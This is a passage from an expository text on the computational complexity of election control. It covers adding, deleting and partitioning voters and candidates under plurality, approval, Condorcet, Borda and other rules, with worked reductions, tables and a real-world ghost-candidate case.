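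A simple greedy method isn't enough even here. For example, suppose a rule takes 3 points from the candidate in last place, 2 from the one just above, and none from anybody else. Two manipulators face three rivals who lead p by 4, 3 and 3 points. A greedy method would put the strongest rival last on one ballot, leaving only one last place for the other two rivals, who both need one. The only solution is to put the strongest rival second from last on both ballots, so that it loses 4 points, and each of the others last once.

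Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm first decides how often each rival takes each kind of place, without yet filling in individual ballots. It goes through the rivals one by one, tracking how many last and second-from-last places the coalition has used. With k manipulators, there are at most (k + 1)² combinations to store for each rival, so the table stays small. The exponent is larger for rules with more point values, but it doesn't depend on the size of the election.

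The coalition then has to turn these totals into ballots. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor show that this is always possible, using Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the conditions under which everyone in a group can get a different partner from their own list of acceptable ones. Davies and colleagues proved the same for Borda. If the manipulators can hand out the right number of copies of each score, and each candidate gets as many scores as there are manipulators, they can always rearrange the scores into valid ballots. In both cases, the hard part is choosing the totals. Under Borda, the coalition must track a separate count for every place, and the table grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

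Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjecture that some scoring rules outside their theorem lie strictly between P and NP-complete. If so, no theorem can classify every scoring rule as either in P or NP-complete. Rules whose point values are small and increase in number very slowly have algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial.

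## Adding and deleting voters

A chair who adds or deletes voters can only decide whose ballots count, while manipulators choose what to put on their own ballots. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) interprets adding a voter as persuading someone to vote who had planned to abstain, and deleting a voter as persuading someone to abstain who had planned to vote. The chair need not be a politician. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) mention a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when some dissatisfied students are away.

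Adding or deleting voters leaves the list of candidates fixed. When the list is short and all voters have equal weight, it is easy to find which voters to add or delete, so the hard cases in this section all involve many candidates. Their difficulty depends mostly on how many candidates a single ballot affects.

### Counting under plurality

Suppose w has 40 votes, x has 35 and p has 33, and the chair wants p to win alone. Only new voters who rank p first can help. Since p trails w by 7 votes, the chair must add 8 of them, which brings p to 41. Any 8 will do, so the chair succeeds if the pool has at least 8 such voters and the limit allows 8 additions. Otherwise the chair cannot make p win alone by adding voters.

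Bartholdi and colleagues use this method to prove that plurality is vulnerable to adding voters. In their proof, the chair registers only as many voters as the favoured candidate trails by. This would produce a tie, so a chair who needs an outright win has to register one more.

To make p win by deleting voters instead, the chair must bring every rival below p. Here w must lose 8 votes and x must lose 3, so the chair deletes 11 voters. Adding takes fewer voters because each new vote for p narrows the gap to both rivals, whereas deleting a w-voter narrows only the gap to w. Deletion also fails if p has no votes, since the best the chair can do is leave everyone on zero. For both adding and deleting, one pass through the ballots is enough to work out what the chair needs to do.

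Counting works under plurality because each ballot gives a point to only one candidate. Every voter who ranks p first is equally useful to the chair, no matter who else joins. Bartholdi and colleagues contrast this with cases that have cross-effects, where a voter's usefulness depends on which other voters the chair adds or deletes. These effects make counting insufficient under other rules.

Control is just as easy under veto, but the roles of adding and deleting voters are reversed. A chair who adds voters must add enough who veto each rival separately, while a chair who deletes voters removes those who veto p, and each deletion helps p against every rival at once.

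### Condorcet voting and exact covers

Under Condorcet voting, each new voter adds a vote to one side of every pairwise contest. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that control by adding voters is NP-complete under this rule, using a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. Given a list of items and a list of permitted triples, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. This generalizes the staffing problem from the first section, where each triple had to consist of a worker, a machine and a shift.

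With twelve items, the reduction produces an election with thirteen candidates: one for each item, and c, whom the chair wants to elect.

- One registered voter ranks all twelve items above c, so c trails every rival by one vote to none.
- The pool contains one voter for each triple. This voter ranks the three items in the triple first, then c, then the other nine items.
- The chair may add at most four voters.

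Each voter in the pool helps c against nine rivals and hurts c against three. If the chair adds four of them, the contest between c and a given rival depends on how many of the four rank that rival above c:

| Added voters who rank the rival above c | Votes for the rival | Votes for c | Winner of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | c |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | c |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | the rival |

So no rival can appear in two of the chosen triples. Four triples have twelve places and there are twelve rivals, so each rival must appear exactly once, and the triples form an exact cover. Adding fewer than four voters doesn't work. With three, any rival in one of the added voters' triples draws with c two votes to two, and c needs a strict majority.

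For a general problem with 3t items, the reduction uses t − 3 registered voters, and the chair may add up to t more. The registered voters put c far enough behind that c can win each contest with at most one new vote against it, and can withstand that one vote only if the chair adds all t voters.

If one voter's triple is {1, 2, 3} and another's is {3, 4, 5}, either voter may belong to a successful group, but no successful group contains both. Because of such cross-effects, a chair who looks at the voters one at a time cannot tell which to choose.

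Deleting voters is also NP-complete, and Bartholdi and colleagues again prove this by reduction from exact cover. In their construction, c ties with every rival, there are three times as many rivals as permitted deletions, and no voter supports more than three rivals against c. To break all the ties, the chair must delete voters who each support three rivals, with no rival supported by two of the deleted voters.

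### Approval voting

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved that approval voting, which compares candidates by their totals instead of in pairwise contests, is also resistant to control by adding voters and by deleting voters. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* contains a particularly short proof for adding voters, which starts from the set cover problem. Suppose a district has several possible sites for fire stations, each within reach of some of its villages. The problem is to decide whether the district can choose at most k sites so that every village is within reach of at least one.

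In the corresponding election, each village is a rival of p, and there are no registered voters at first. The pool contains one voter for each possible site, who approves p and every village that the site cannot reach. Every added voter approves p, so a rival ties with p only if every added voter also approves that rival. For p to win alone, each village must have at least one added voter who does not approve it, which means at least one chosen site reaches it. The chair can therefore succeed with k voters exactly when k fire stations are enough.

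As under Condorcet voting, a voter's effect on p's position depends on the rival. Each voter in the pool improves p's position against some rivals and leaves it unchanged against others, so the chair needs a group whose votes together put p ahead of every rival.

### Two rivals or three

Under approval voting, a voter can affect any number of rivals. Under t-approval and t-veto, that number is fixed, so it is possible to find the value of t at which the chair's task becomes hard. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) finds this value for both adding and deleting voters under each rule, counting a tie for first place as a win.

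| Attack | Ballots worth adding or deleting | Rivals on each | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding under t-approval | Approve p and t − 1 rivals | t − 1 | t ≤ 3 | t ≥ 4 |
| Deleting under t-approval | Approve t rivals and not p | t | t ≤ 2 | t ≥ 3 |
| Adding under t-veto | Veto t rivals and not p | t | t ≤ 2 | t ≥ 3 |
| Deleting under t-veto | Veto p and t − 1 rivals | t − 1 | t ≤ 3 | t ≥ 4 |

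In each row, the problem is easy as long as a useful ballot names at most two rivals, and NP-complete from three onwards.

Under 2-approval, each ballot that approves p also approves exactly one rival, so the chair can still solve the problem by counting. A chair who may add ten voters plans to add ten who approve p, or all such voters if the pool has fewer. This fixes p's final score, which determines how many extra points each rival can receive without preventing p from winning. The chair accepts ballots for each rival up to that limit and checks whether the total reaches the planned number.

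When each ballot approves three rivals, the chair has to solve a problem like the staffing one. The 3-approval version in the first section was hard only because the chair had to add exactly two voters and could not add none. Lin's reduction for 4-approval avoids the need for this rule by putting p on every ballot in the pool. Suppose registered voters have given one point each to Ann, Bo, the lathe, the press, the morning and the evening, and none to p. Each permitted triple becomes a voter who approves p and the three names in the triple, and the chair may add at most two voters.

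If the chair adds one voter, p has one point and three of the names have two each. If the chair adds two voters, p has two points and ties for first place only if no name appears on both ballots. The chair therefore has to add exactly two voters with disjoint triples, even though the limit allows fewer.

### Matching ballots

When a useful ballot names two rivals of the chair's preferred candidate, p, the chair can draw the election as a network, with candidates as nodes and each ballot as a line joining the two candidates it names. For example, suppose the chair can delete voters under 2-approval, and six voters approve the pairs {p, e}, {f, a}, {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {d, g}. Then a, b, c and d have two points each, and everyone else, including p, has one. If a tie for first place is enough for p, the chair has to take at least one point from each of a, b, c and d.

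The chair can lower all four rivals enough by deleting two ballots, a–b and c–d. If the chair deletes b–c first, a and d still need one deletion each, which makes three in total. Each of these three ballots names two rivals who are one point too high, so the chair cannot choose between the ballots from the rivals' totals alone.

The chair can solve the problem by choosing which ballots to keep. Deleting p's supporters never helps the chair, so p keeps its one point, and each rival can keep at most one line. The largest set of lines within this limit is f–a, b–c and d–g, which leaves two lines to delete. In general, each rival can keep as many lines as p has points. Finding the largest such set is a matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Lin uses the same idea for adding voters under 3-approval, where each useful ballot contains p and the line joins the other two names.

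A chair may also have to replace voters, for instance in a parliament with a fixed number of seats, by deleting up to k and adding the same number from the pool. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, proved that this is in P under 2-approval, which had been the last open control problem of its kind for t-approval and t-veto. In their example, k is 3 and the ballots are:

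| Ballot | Registered | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| p and b | 2 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 0 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 0 | 2 |
| p and a | 0 | 1 |

Initially b has 5 points, p and a have 2 each, and c has 1. The chair should keep both of p's registered supporters and add the one in the pool, so that p finishes with 3. The chair must then choose five ballots in all that give no rival more than 3 points. At least two of them must come from registered voters, since only three voters may be new.

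The difficulty is that the matching must contain an exact number of ballots, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for some matching problems that demand an exact number of lines of a given kind. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra avoid this by giving every candidate a capacity of 3 and requiring the matching to fill every place. The four candidates then have 12 places, and five ballots fill 10. An extra point x, joined to every rival, has to fill the other 2, so the matching must contain exactly five ballots.

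Lines for registered voters have weight 1 and all other lines have weight 0. The chair can succeed exactly when some matching fills every capacity and has a weight of at least 2. One such matching keeps the two p–b ballots and adds p–a and both copies of a–c. Then p and a have 3 points each, b and c have 2 each, and x has one line to b and one to c.

### Deleting a veto is like adding an approval

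Lin's thresholds for deleting voters under t-veto are the same as those for adding voters under t-approval, and Faliszewski and colleagues show why. Suppose there are five candidates, and a 2-veto voter vetoes p and x, giving one point to each of the other three. Deleting this ballot removes those points, so p and x each gain one point relative to the others. Adding a 2-approval ballot for p and x would have the same effect on the gaps between candidates, which determine who wins. Likewise, deleting an approval ballot has the same effect as adding a veto ballot against the candidates it approves.

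This turns a deletion problem into an addition problem, but the new election has to start with the right scores. To reproduce one t-veto ballot, Faliszewski and colleagues use several t-approval ballots. Each approves one candidate who received a point from the original ballot and gives its other approvals to dummy candidates who cannot win. The same construction works when voters have different weights.

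A fast algorithm for adding voters therefore also handles deletion under the mirror-image rule. Hardness proofs do not transfer as easily. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor explain that a chair who adds voters cannot remove registered ones, so a proof can use registered ballots to set up whatever scores it needs. A chair who deletes voters can remove any ballot, including those that only set the scores, so a hardness proof for deletion must make those ballots unattractive to delete. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor found no single way to do this for all rules and proved hardness separately for different groups of scoring rules. They found that deletion is hard in exactly the cases that the mirror image predicts.

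### All the other scoring rules

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, extended the classification for adding voters far beyond t-approval and t-veto. A scoring rule is pure if the list of point values for each number of candidates comes from the previous list by inserting one more value. All the scoring rules defined in the first section are pure. Adding voters takes polynomial time under these pure rules:

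- t-approval for t up to 3, and t-veto for t up to 2;
- any rule that gives points only to the top two places;
- the rule that gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for every place in between.

For every other pure scoring rule, including Borda, the problem is NP-complete. Multiplying all the point values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not create a new rule because the winners stay the same.

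The hardness proof covers most rules by making their ballots work like those of 4-approval or 3-veto. If the top four places are worth more than most others, a ballot can reward p and three chosen rivals, and if the bottom three are worth less than most others, it can penalize three chosen rivals. Any rule that uses at least seven different point values for some number of candidates falls into one of these cases. The remaining rules distinguish only a few places at the top or bottom, and small differences among them can change the complexity of control. Control by adding voters is easy when each of the top three places earns 1 point, but NP-complete when they earn 3, 2 and 1 points.

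The control problem is easy for the rule that gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for every place in between. Subtracting 1 from each value leaves the winners unchanged and makes first place worth 1, last place −1 and the rest 0, so each new ballot in effect moves one point from the candidate it ranks last to the one it ranks first. Suppose p has 5 points, a has 6, b has 5 and c has 4, and the chair wants p to share first place. The pool of voters who can be added contains one who ranks b first and a last, and another who ranks c first and b last. Adding only the first voter moves a point from a to b, who then beats p. Adding both moves that point on to c, and all four candidates finish with 5.

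Once the chair has added as many voters who rank p first as the limit allows, the remaining transport problem is to move every surplus point to a rival with room for it, using as few ballots as possible. Standard network flow algorithms solve this in polynomial time. If first place is worth 3 points instead of 2, each ballot takes one point from one candidate but gives two to another, so ballots no longer just move points between candidates. Adding voters is NP-complete under that rule.

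### Stopping a candidate

The hardness results above all concern a chair who wants to elect someone. Faliszewski and colleagues note that preventing a candidate from winning is computationally easy under every scoring rule. The chair tries each rival in turn, ranks the available ballots by how much each would improve that rival's score relative to the target's, and adds the best ones up to the limit, leaving out any that would not help.

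In the nine-voter election of the first section, the Borda scores were 12 for p, 8 for w and 7 for x. Suppose the chair wants to stop p, may add three voters and has this pool:

| Ballot | Voters in the pool | Change in w's score relative to p | Change in x's score relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w > x > p | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| x > w > p | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| p > w > x | 4 | −1 | −2 |

The best three ballots for x give it 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, but x is 5 behind p. The same three ballots give w 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, and w is 4 behind p. Adding them brings w to 13 points while p stays on 12.

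To make the target lose, the chair can pick one rival and consider only the score gap between the two. Each ballot changes that gap by a fixed amount whoever else votes, so the chair first adds the ballots that most favour the rival over the target. If these ballots also lift a third candidate above both, the target still loses. To delete voters instead, the chair first removes the ballots that most favour the target over the rival. A chair who adds voters to elect a candidate w under Borda has to consider w's gap with every rival at once, and that problem is NP-complete.

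*Anyone but Him*, by Hemaspaandra and colleagues, proves that plurality, approval and Condorcet voting are all vulnerable to destructive control by adding and deleting voters. Under Condorcet voting, the chair can stop a candidate by making them lose or tie a single pairwise contest. In the nine-voter election, the Condorcet winner p beats w by only 5 to 4. Adding one voter who ranks w above p ties that contest, so nobody wins.

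## Adding and deleting candidates

In November 2020, the Republican Ileana Garcia won Florida's State Senate District 37 by 32 votes, with 104,630 to 104,598 for the Democratic incumbent, José Javier Rodríguez. Alex Rodriguez, a third candidate with no party affiliation, received 6,382. Carbonaro (2026) recounts in *The 2020 Florida election drama that echoes Alaska's Senate race* that prosecutors accused Frank Artiles, a former Republican state senator, of paying Alex Rodriguez about $50,000 to run so that the shared surname would draw votes away from the incumbent. Alex Rodriguez pleaded guilty to accepting illegal campaign donations and lying on campaign documents, and a jury convicted Artiles in 2024. The state attorney said that Garcia was not involved.

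CBS News' *Ex-state Sen. Artiles gets 5 years probation, 60 days jail* lists Artiles's three convictions, all concerning the money, as contributions above $1,000, conspiracy to make them, and false swearing. The court put the sentence on hold pending an appeal. According to WSVN's *Former state Sen. Frank Artiles sentenced to 5 years probation*, the judge called the overall scheme "mostly legal".

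If all 6,382 people had instead chosen between the other two candidates, the incumbent would have needed 3,208 of their votes to win, a bare majority. Nobody can know whether he would have got that many. State of Elections (2022), an election law blog at William & Mary, notes that some of these voters may have confused the two names and others may really have wanted Alex Rodriguez. Only the voters who wanted him fit the standard model of control, in which a newcomer takes votes only from people who like the newcomer best.

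Officials can also try to remove a candidate. In 2026, Alaska's election authority decided that a second Dan Sullivan, who was running for the Senate against Senator Dan Sullivan, was not a good-faith candidate, but the state's courts put him back on the ballot. He received about 4,760 votes (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The Democrat, Mary Peltola, beat the senator by 12,521 votes (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*), so the senator would have lost even with all of his namesake's votes.

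Both races had one extra candidate to consider. An organiser who knows the ballots can check the effect of one newcomer with a single recount, and of a hundred newcomers, one at a time, with a hundred recounts. The problem becomes hard when the organiser has to find a combination of newcomers that produces the desired result.

### Choosing newcomers under plurality

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that control by adding candidates is NP-hard under plurality, using a reduction from the hitting set problem. Given a collection of sets and a number K, that problem is to find at most K elements that include at least one member of every set. Their example has five elements, nine sets of three, and a K of 2. If the elements are people, numbered 1 to 5, and the sets are committees, the task is to invite at most two people so that every committee has a member present.

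Five people can form ten trios, and all of them are committees except 1, 3 and 4. Inviting 2 and 5 works because it leaves out that trio. Inviting any other pair would leave out an entire committee, so this is the only solution.

The corresponding election has three registered candidates: c, whom the chair wants to elect, the current leader c′, and d. The chair may add any of five newcomers, b1 to b5, one for each person. There are 59 voters:

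| Voters | Number | Vote at first | Effect of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank c first | 13 | c | None |
| Rank c′ first | 12 | c′ | None |
| Rank d first | 15 | d | None |
| One per committee: its three members, then c′ | 9 | c′ | Leaves c′ once any member enters |
| One per person: that newcomer, then c | 5 | c | Leaves c if that newcomer enters |
| One per person: that newcomer, then c′ | 5 | c′ | Leaves c′ if that newcomer enters |

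Bartholdi and colleagues print 16 voters for d in their illustration, but their general formula gives 15, and with 16 the intended solution would only produce a tie. With 15, the votes come out as follows:

| Newcomers | c | c′ | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 26 | 15 | c′ wins |
| b2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | c′ wins |
| b1 and b3 | 16 | 16 | 15 | c and c′ tie |
| b2 and b5 | 16 | 15 | 15 | c wins |
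| b1, b2 and b5 | 15 | 14 | 15 | c and d tie |
| All five | 13 | 12 | 15 | d wins |

No newcomer ever gets more than eight votes, so the contest is always between the original three.

At first c trails c′ by eight votes. Each newcomer takes one vote from c and one from c′ in the last two groups of voters, so the gap doesn't change. Only the committee voters can close it, and c needs all nine of them to stop voting for c′ in order to win. That happens exactly when every committee has a member among the newcomers. If b1 and b3 are added, the committee of 2, 4 and 5 has no member among them, so its voter stays with c′ and the two candidates tie.

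Candidate d always gets 15 votes, so the chair cannot simply add everybody. Candidate c starts three votes ahead of d and loses one for each candidate added, so c stays ahead only if the chair adds at most two.

With n sets, m elements and a limit of K, the reduction uses 2n − m voters for c, 2n − m − 1 for c′ and 2n − K − 1 for d, plus the other three groups. Suppose the chair adds j newcomers who between them hit h of the sets. Then:

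- c has 2n − j votes,
- c′ has 3n − 1 − j − h votes,
- d has 2n − K − 1 votes.

So c beats c′ only if h = n, and beats d only if j is at most K. A fast method for the chair's problem would also solve hitting set. The problem is hard even though the chair may add any number of newcomers, because the votes for d alone impose the limit of K.

Unlike adding voters under plurality, adding candidates has cross-effects. Alone, b2 and b5 each take six committee votes from c′, but together they take nine, because three committees include both. The chair therefore cannot give each newcomer a fixed value and pick the best ones.

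How much this matters depends on how many people might stand. With five possible newcomers there are only 32 groups to try, which a person could check by hand. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that elections usually have far fewer candidates than voters, and conclude only that candidate control under plurality is likely to be impractical when there are "sufficiently many" candidates.

### Deleting candidates under plurality

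When a candidate drops out, their voters move to their next choices, which may not be the candidate the chair is trying to help. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that control by deleting candidates is also NP-hard under plurality, by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem they used for Condorcet voting in the previous section.

Suppose there are 18 items, so an exact cover needs six triples. The election has one candidate for each permitted triple, one for each item, the chair's favourite c, the current leader w, and six fillers. The chair may delete six candidates. At the start, w has five votes, each item candidate and triple candidate has four, and c has none.

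Of the four voters who support a triple, one ranks c second and the other three each rank a different item in the triple second. Deleting the triple therefore gives one vote to c and one to each item in the triple. If the chair deletes six triples that don't overlap, c has six votes, every item has five, w still has five, and c wins. If two of the deleted triples share an item, that item also reaches six votes and ties with c.

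The chair has no other way to succeed. Every other voter ranks at least seven candidates above c, more than the chair can remove. The five voters who support w rank the same six fillers next, in the same order, so after any six deletions they still all vote for the same candidate. To beat that candidate, c needs six votes, so all six deletions must be triples.

In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that destructive control, which aims to stop a candidate from winning, is also NP-complete under plurality, whether by adding or by deleting candidates. The ranking method that makes destructive voter control easy doesn't work here, because a newcomer's effect on the gap between the target and a rival depends on who else enters.

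### Condorcet and approval voting

Candidate control is much simpler when how two candidates compare doesn't depend on who else is running. Under Condorcet voting, the result of each pairwise contest depends only on the two candidates in it. Under approval voting, a candidate's total depends only on how many voters approve of that candidate.

Approval voting, like Condorcet voting, is therefore immune to adding candidates to make c win, because newcomers do not remove the rival who kept c from winning. Deleting candidates can work under either rule, and the chair can easily tell when it will. The chair lists the rivals who beat or tie c and checks whether there are few enough to remove. If c has 20 approvals and the others have 25, 22, 20 and 12, the chair must delete three candidates for c to win alone, or two if a tie is enough.

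| | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates to elect one | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Adding candidates to stop one | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates to elect one | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates to stop one | Resistant | Immune | Immune |

Bartholdi and colleagues found the constructive results for plurality and Condorcet voting, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues found the rest. For Condorcet voting, the pattern is the reverse of the one for voters, where making a chosen candidate win is NP-complete whether the chair adds or deletes voters.

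The immunity of approval voting depends on the formal model's assumption that each voter decides in advance which of the possible candidates to approve, and keeps to that decision whoever stands. Real voters may instead judge candidates against the others running. Suppose the nine voters of the first section approve only their favourite among those running. When x leaves the race, the two x-voters approve p, whereas in the formal model they would approve nobody. The election then behaves like plurality and the immunity disappears, although the ballot paper and the counting method are the same.

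### The axiom behind immunity

Economists called the property that protects these rules the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) before anyone studied control. WARP requires that a winner among some set of candidates also wins among every smaller set that includes that winner. Plurality violates WARP, since in the nine-voter election w wins against p and x but loses to p once x is removed.

Bartholdi and colleagues noticed that a rule that satisfies WARP must be immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because a candidate who wins after newcomers enter must already have been winning without them. Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Control in the Presence of Manipulators*, point out that the converse also holds, and that WARP is equivalent to immunity to destructive control by deleting candidates. Both conditions mean that deleting rivals can never make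 a winner stop winning.

These equivalences hold when a tie for first place counts as winning. When a candidate has to win alone, the matching axiom is unique-WARP, which requires a sole winner to remain the sole winner in every smaller set of candidates that includes them. Condorcet and approval voting satisfy both versions of the axiom.

The two immunities go together because adding and deleting undo each other. If adding x to a race between w and p stops p from winning, then deleting x from the three-way race makes p win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this to show that a rule is susceptible to adding candidates to elect someone exactly when it is susceptible to deleting candidates to stop someone. Likewise, it is susceptible to deleting candidates to elect someone exactly when it is susceptible to adding candidates to stop someone.

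The pairing concerns only whether control is ever possible. It gives no general way to turn an algorithm for one problem into one for the other, because the two chairs start from different elections and have different goals. WARP can make candidate control easy to compute, in addition to limiting what such control can achieve. Fitzsimmons and colleagues use it to simplify some problems of partitioning candidates.

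### Does candidate control have an impossibility theorem?

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, practically every voting rule with three or more candidates can be manipulated by misreporting preferences. Condorcet and approval voting, however, are each immune to two of the four forms of candidate control. A short proof shows that no reasonable rule is immune to all four.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule voiced if a candidate who stands alone always wins. In any two-candidate election under a voiced rule, at least one candidate is not the sole winner, and deleting the other makes that candidate win. So every voiced rule is susceptible to deleting candidates to elect someone and, by the pairing above, to adding candidates to stop someone.

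This result covers more rules than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does, since it includes dictatorships. If one voter decides everything, a chair can still elect that voter's second choice by deleting the first. But the result is much less surprising, because a chair who can remove all of a candidate's opponents can make that candidate win under any counting method. The useful question is whether a rule can have the other two immunities, that is, whether it can satisfy WARP.

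Condorcet and approval voting satisfy WARP, but Condorcet voting sometimes elects nobody, and approval voting doesn't use rankings. A rule that always elects somebody from ranked ballots, and follows the majority when only two candidates run, cannot satisfy WARP. The three voters from the first section show why, since their ballots make a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Suppose the rule elects a, alone or in a tie. If b leaves the race, c beats a by two votes to one, and a no longer wins. In the same way, b stops winning if c leaves, and c stops winning if a leaves, so the rule violates WARP whichever candidate it elects.

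Economists have proved a stronger result by asking when candidates would choose to enter or leave a race themselves. In the nine-voter election, x cannot win but can make p win instead of w by withdrawing, and would gain from doing so if x prefers p to w. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) considers voting procedures that respect unanimity, meaning that they elect any candidate whom all the voters rank first. It proves that under every such procedure except dictatorship, there is some election in which a candidate who doesn't win can change the result by entering or leaving. The theorem covers only procedures that pick one winner from ranked ballots, which is why it doesn't apply to Condorcet or approval voting.

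If a losing candidate's exit changes the winner, the old winner is still running but no longer wins, which violates WARP. So any procedure the theorem covers is susceptible to deleting candidates to keep someone from winning, and to adding candidates to make someone win. This result is candidate control's closest counterpart to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and it also exempts dictatorships.

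The two theorems differ in who must want the change. A false ballot counts as manipulation only if the voter who casts it prefers the new result, whereas any change of winner is useful to some possible chair, because a chair could favour any candidate.

### Candidate control with few voters

All the hardness proofs so far use many candidates and a number of voters that grows with the size of the problem, which is a poor fit for elections with few voters. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a university hiring committee, in which a handful of people may have to choose among hundreds of applicants. Somebody usually shortens the list before the vote and so has a chance to delete candidates, and members can ask for rejected applicants to be put back on the list. Members of a small group may also know each other well enough to predict each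 other's votes, so the assumption that the chair knows every ballot is more plausible here than in a public election.

Under plurality, a small committee gives almost no protection against deletion. Suppose there are ten voters and a tie for first place is enough for p. The chair can decide which voters should end up voting for p, which leaves 1,024 groups to try. For each group, the method is mechanical:

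1. Delete every candidate whom some member of the group ranks above p.
2. If a rival now has more votes than the group has members, delete that rival. Under plurality, a candidate who stays in the race never loses votes when others leave, so no later deletion could solve the problem.
3. Repeat the second step until no rival has too many votes, and then check whether the number of deletions is within the limit.

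The number of groups doubles with each extra voter, but the work for each group grows only moderately with the number of candidates. A computer can easily handle ten voters and three hundred applicants. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this one, whose running time may grow steeply with the number of voters but where the exponent on the number of candidates does not depend on the number of voters.

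Adding candidates under plurality is harder. A newcomer without votes changes nothing, so the chair needs to check only groups of newcomers no larger than the number of voters. With 100 possible newcomers, there are 166,751 such groups for three voters and more than 17 trillion for ten. Checking them all takes polynomial time for any fixed number of voters, but the exponent rises with that number. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed.

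They obtained these results for constructive control, together with the earlier ones they tabulate:

| Rule | Adding candidates to elect one | Deleting candidates to elect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Exponent rises with the number of voters | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Veto | Exponent rises with the number of voters | Exponent rises with the number of voters |
| Maximin | NP-hard with 10 voters | Polynomial for any number of voters |
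| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters | NP-hard with 10 voters |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 20 voters | NP-hard with 26 voters |

Deleting candidates is NP-complete under both plurality and veto when there are many voters, but the second step of the method above does not work for veto. Deleting a candidate under veto passes that candidate's vetoes on to others, so a rival can do worse when another candidate leaves.

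Under Borda, control by adding or deleting candidates remains computationally hard even with ten voters. Control by deleting voters can't be hard in this way, because the chair would have only 1,024 groups of voters to consider. The number of ways to add or delete candidates doesn't shrink when there are few voters.

Stopping a candidate from winning is easy for every rule in the table when there are few voters, and for Borda, maximin and Copeland it takes polynomial time however many voters there are. Under Borda, adding a candidate y gives one extra point to everyone whom a voter ranks above y. A ballot therefore changes the gap between the target and a given rival only if it ranks y between them, and this effect does not depend on who else enters. So the chair can take one rival at a time and rank the newcomers by how much they help that rival against the target, as with ballots in the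 previous section. If the rival is one of the newcomers, the chair adds that candidate first. Electing a candidate is hard under Borda because the chair must close the gap with every rival at once, including those just added.

The pattern changes if candidates come in groups. A hiring committee that rejects one applicant for having too few publications may also have to reject everyone with fewer. Chen and colleagues model this by giving each candidate a bundle of others who leave with that candidate. They prove that deciding whether deleting bundles can make a particular candidate win is NP-hard even with a single voter, under every rule that respects unanimity.

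The fire station problem from the previous section shows how it can be hard for the chair to decide which candidates to delete, even with one voter. Each village is a candidate the voter ranks above p, and each possible site is a candidate the voter ranks below p. Deleting a site also deletes every village within its reach. With one voter, the rule elects that voter's favorite remaining candidate, so p wins only when all the villages are gone. The chair can make p win with k deletions exactly when k fire stations can reach every village.

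## Partitioning voters or candidates

A chair who cannot add or remove voters or candidates may still be able to decide which candidates face each other. Fitzsimmons and colleagues give the example of a university department that is hiring. Its chair splits the faculty into two panels, one to identify the strong teachers among the applicants and one to identify the strong researchers. Every applicant is considered and every faculty member votes, but the choice of panels can determine who reaches the final vote.

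Bartholdi and colleagues defined three schemes of this kind:

| Scheme | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Partition of candidates | All voters choose among one group of candidates | The survivors face the other group, whose members skip the first round |
| Run-off partition of candidates | All voters choose within each of two groups of candidates | The survivors of both groups face each other |
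| Partition of voters | Each of two committees of voters chooses among all the candidates | The nominees of both committees face each other |

All voters take part in the final, and the same voting rule applies in both rounds. Each voter keeps the same ranking in both rounds, since changing it would be a form of manipulation. The chair may split the candidates or voters in any way, and one part may be empty.

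### When the first round ends in a tie

Who survives a first-round contest depends on how the election treats ties. Under the ties-eliminate rule, only a candidate who wins alone advances, so a tie for first place eliminates everyone in that contest. Under ties-promote, everyone tied for first place advances. Bartholdi and colleagues avoided the issue in their algorithm for plurality by requiring the chair to find a split without ties. Hemaspaandra and colleagues introduced the two rules and showed how much the choice between them matters.

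In one of their examples, two voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > a > b. The rule is plurality, and the chair puts the last voter alone in a committee. That committee nominates c, while the other four voters split evenly between a and b. If ties eliminate, c is the only finalist and wins, although four of the five voters rank c last. If ties promote, all three candidates reach the final, where a and b get two votes each and c gets one.

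Partitioning candidates works the same way under approval voting. Suppose two rivals have 25 approvals each and p has 20. If the chair puts everyone except p in the first round and tied candidates are eliminated, both rivals are out and p wins the final alone. If tied candidates advance instead, both rivals always reach the final, and no partition can help p.

| | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
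|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting candidates to elect one | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable if ties eliminate, immune if ties promote |
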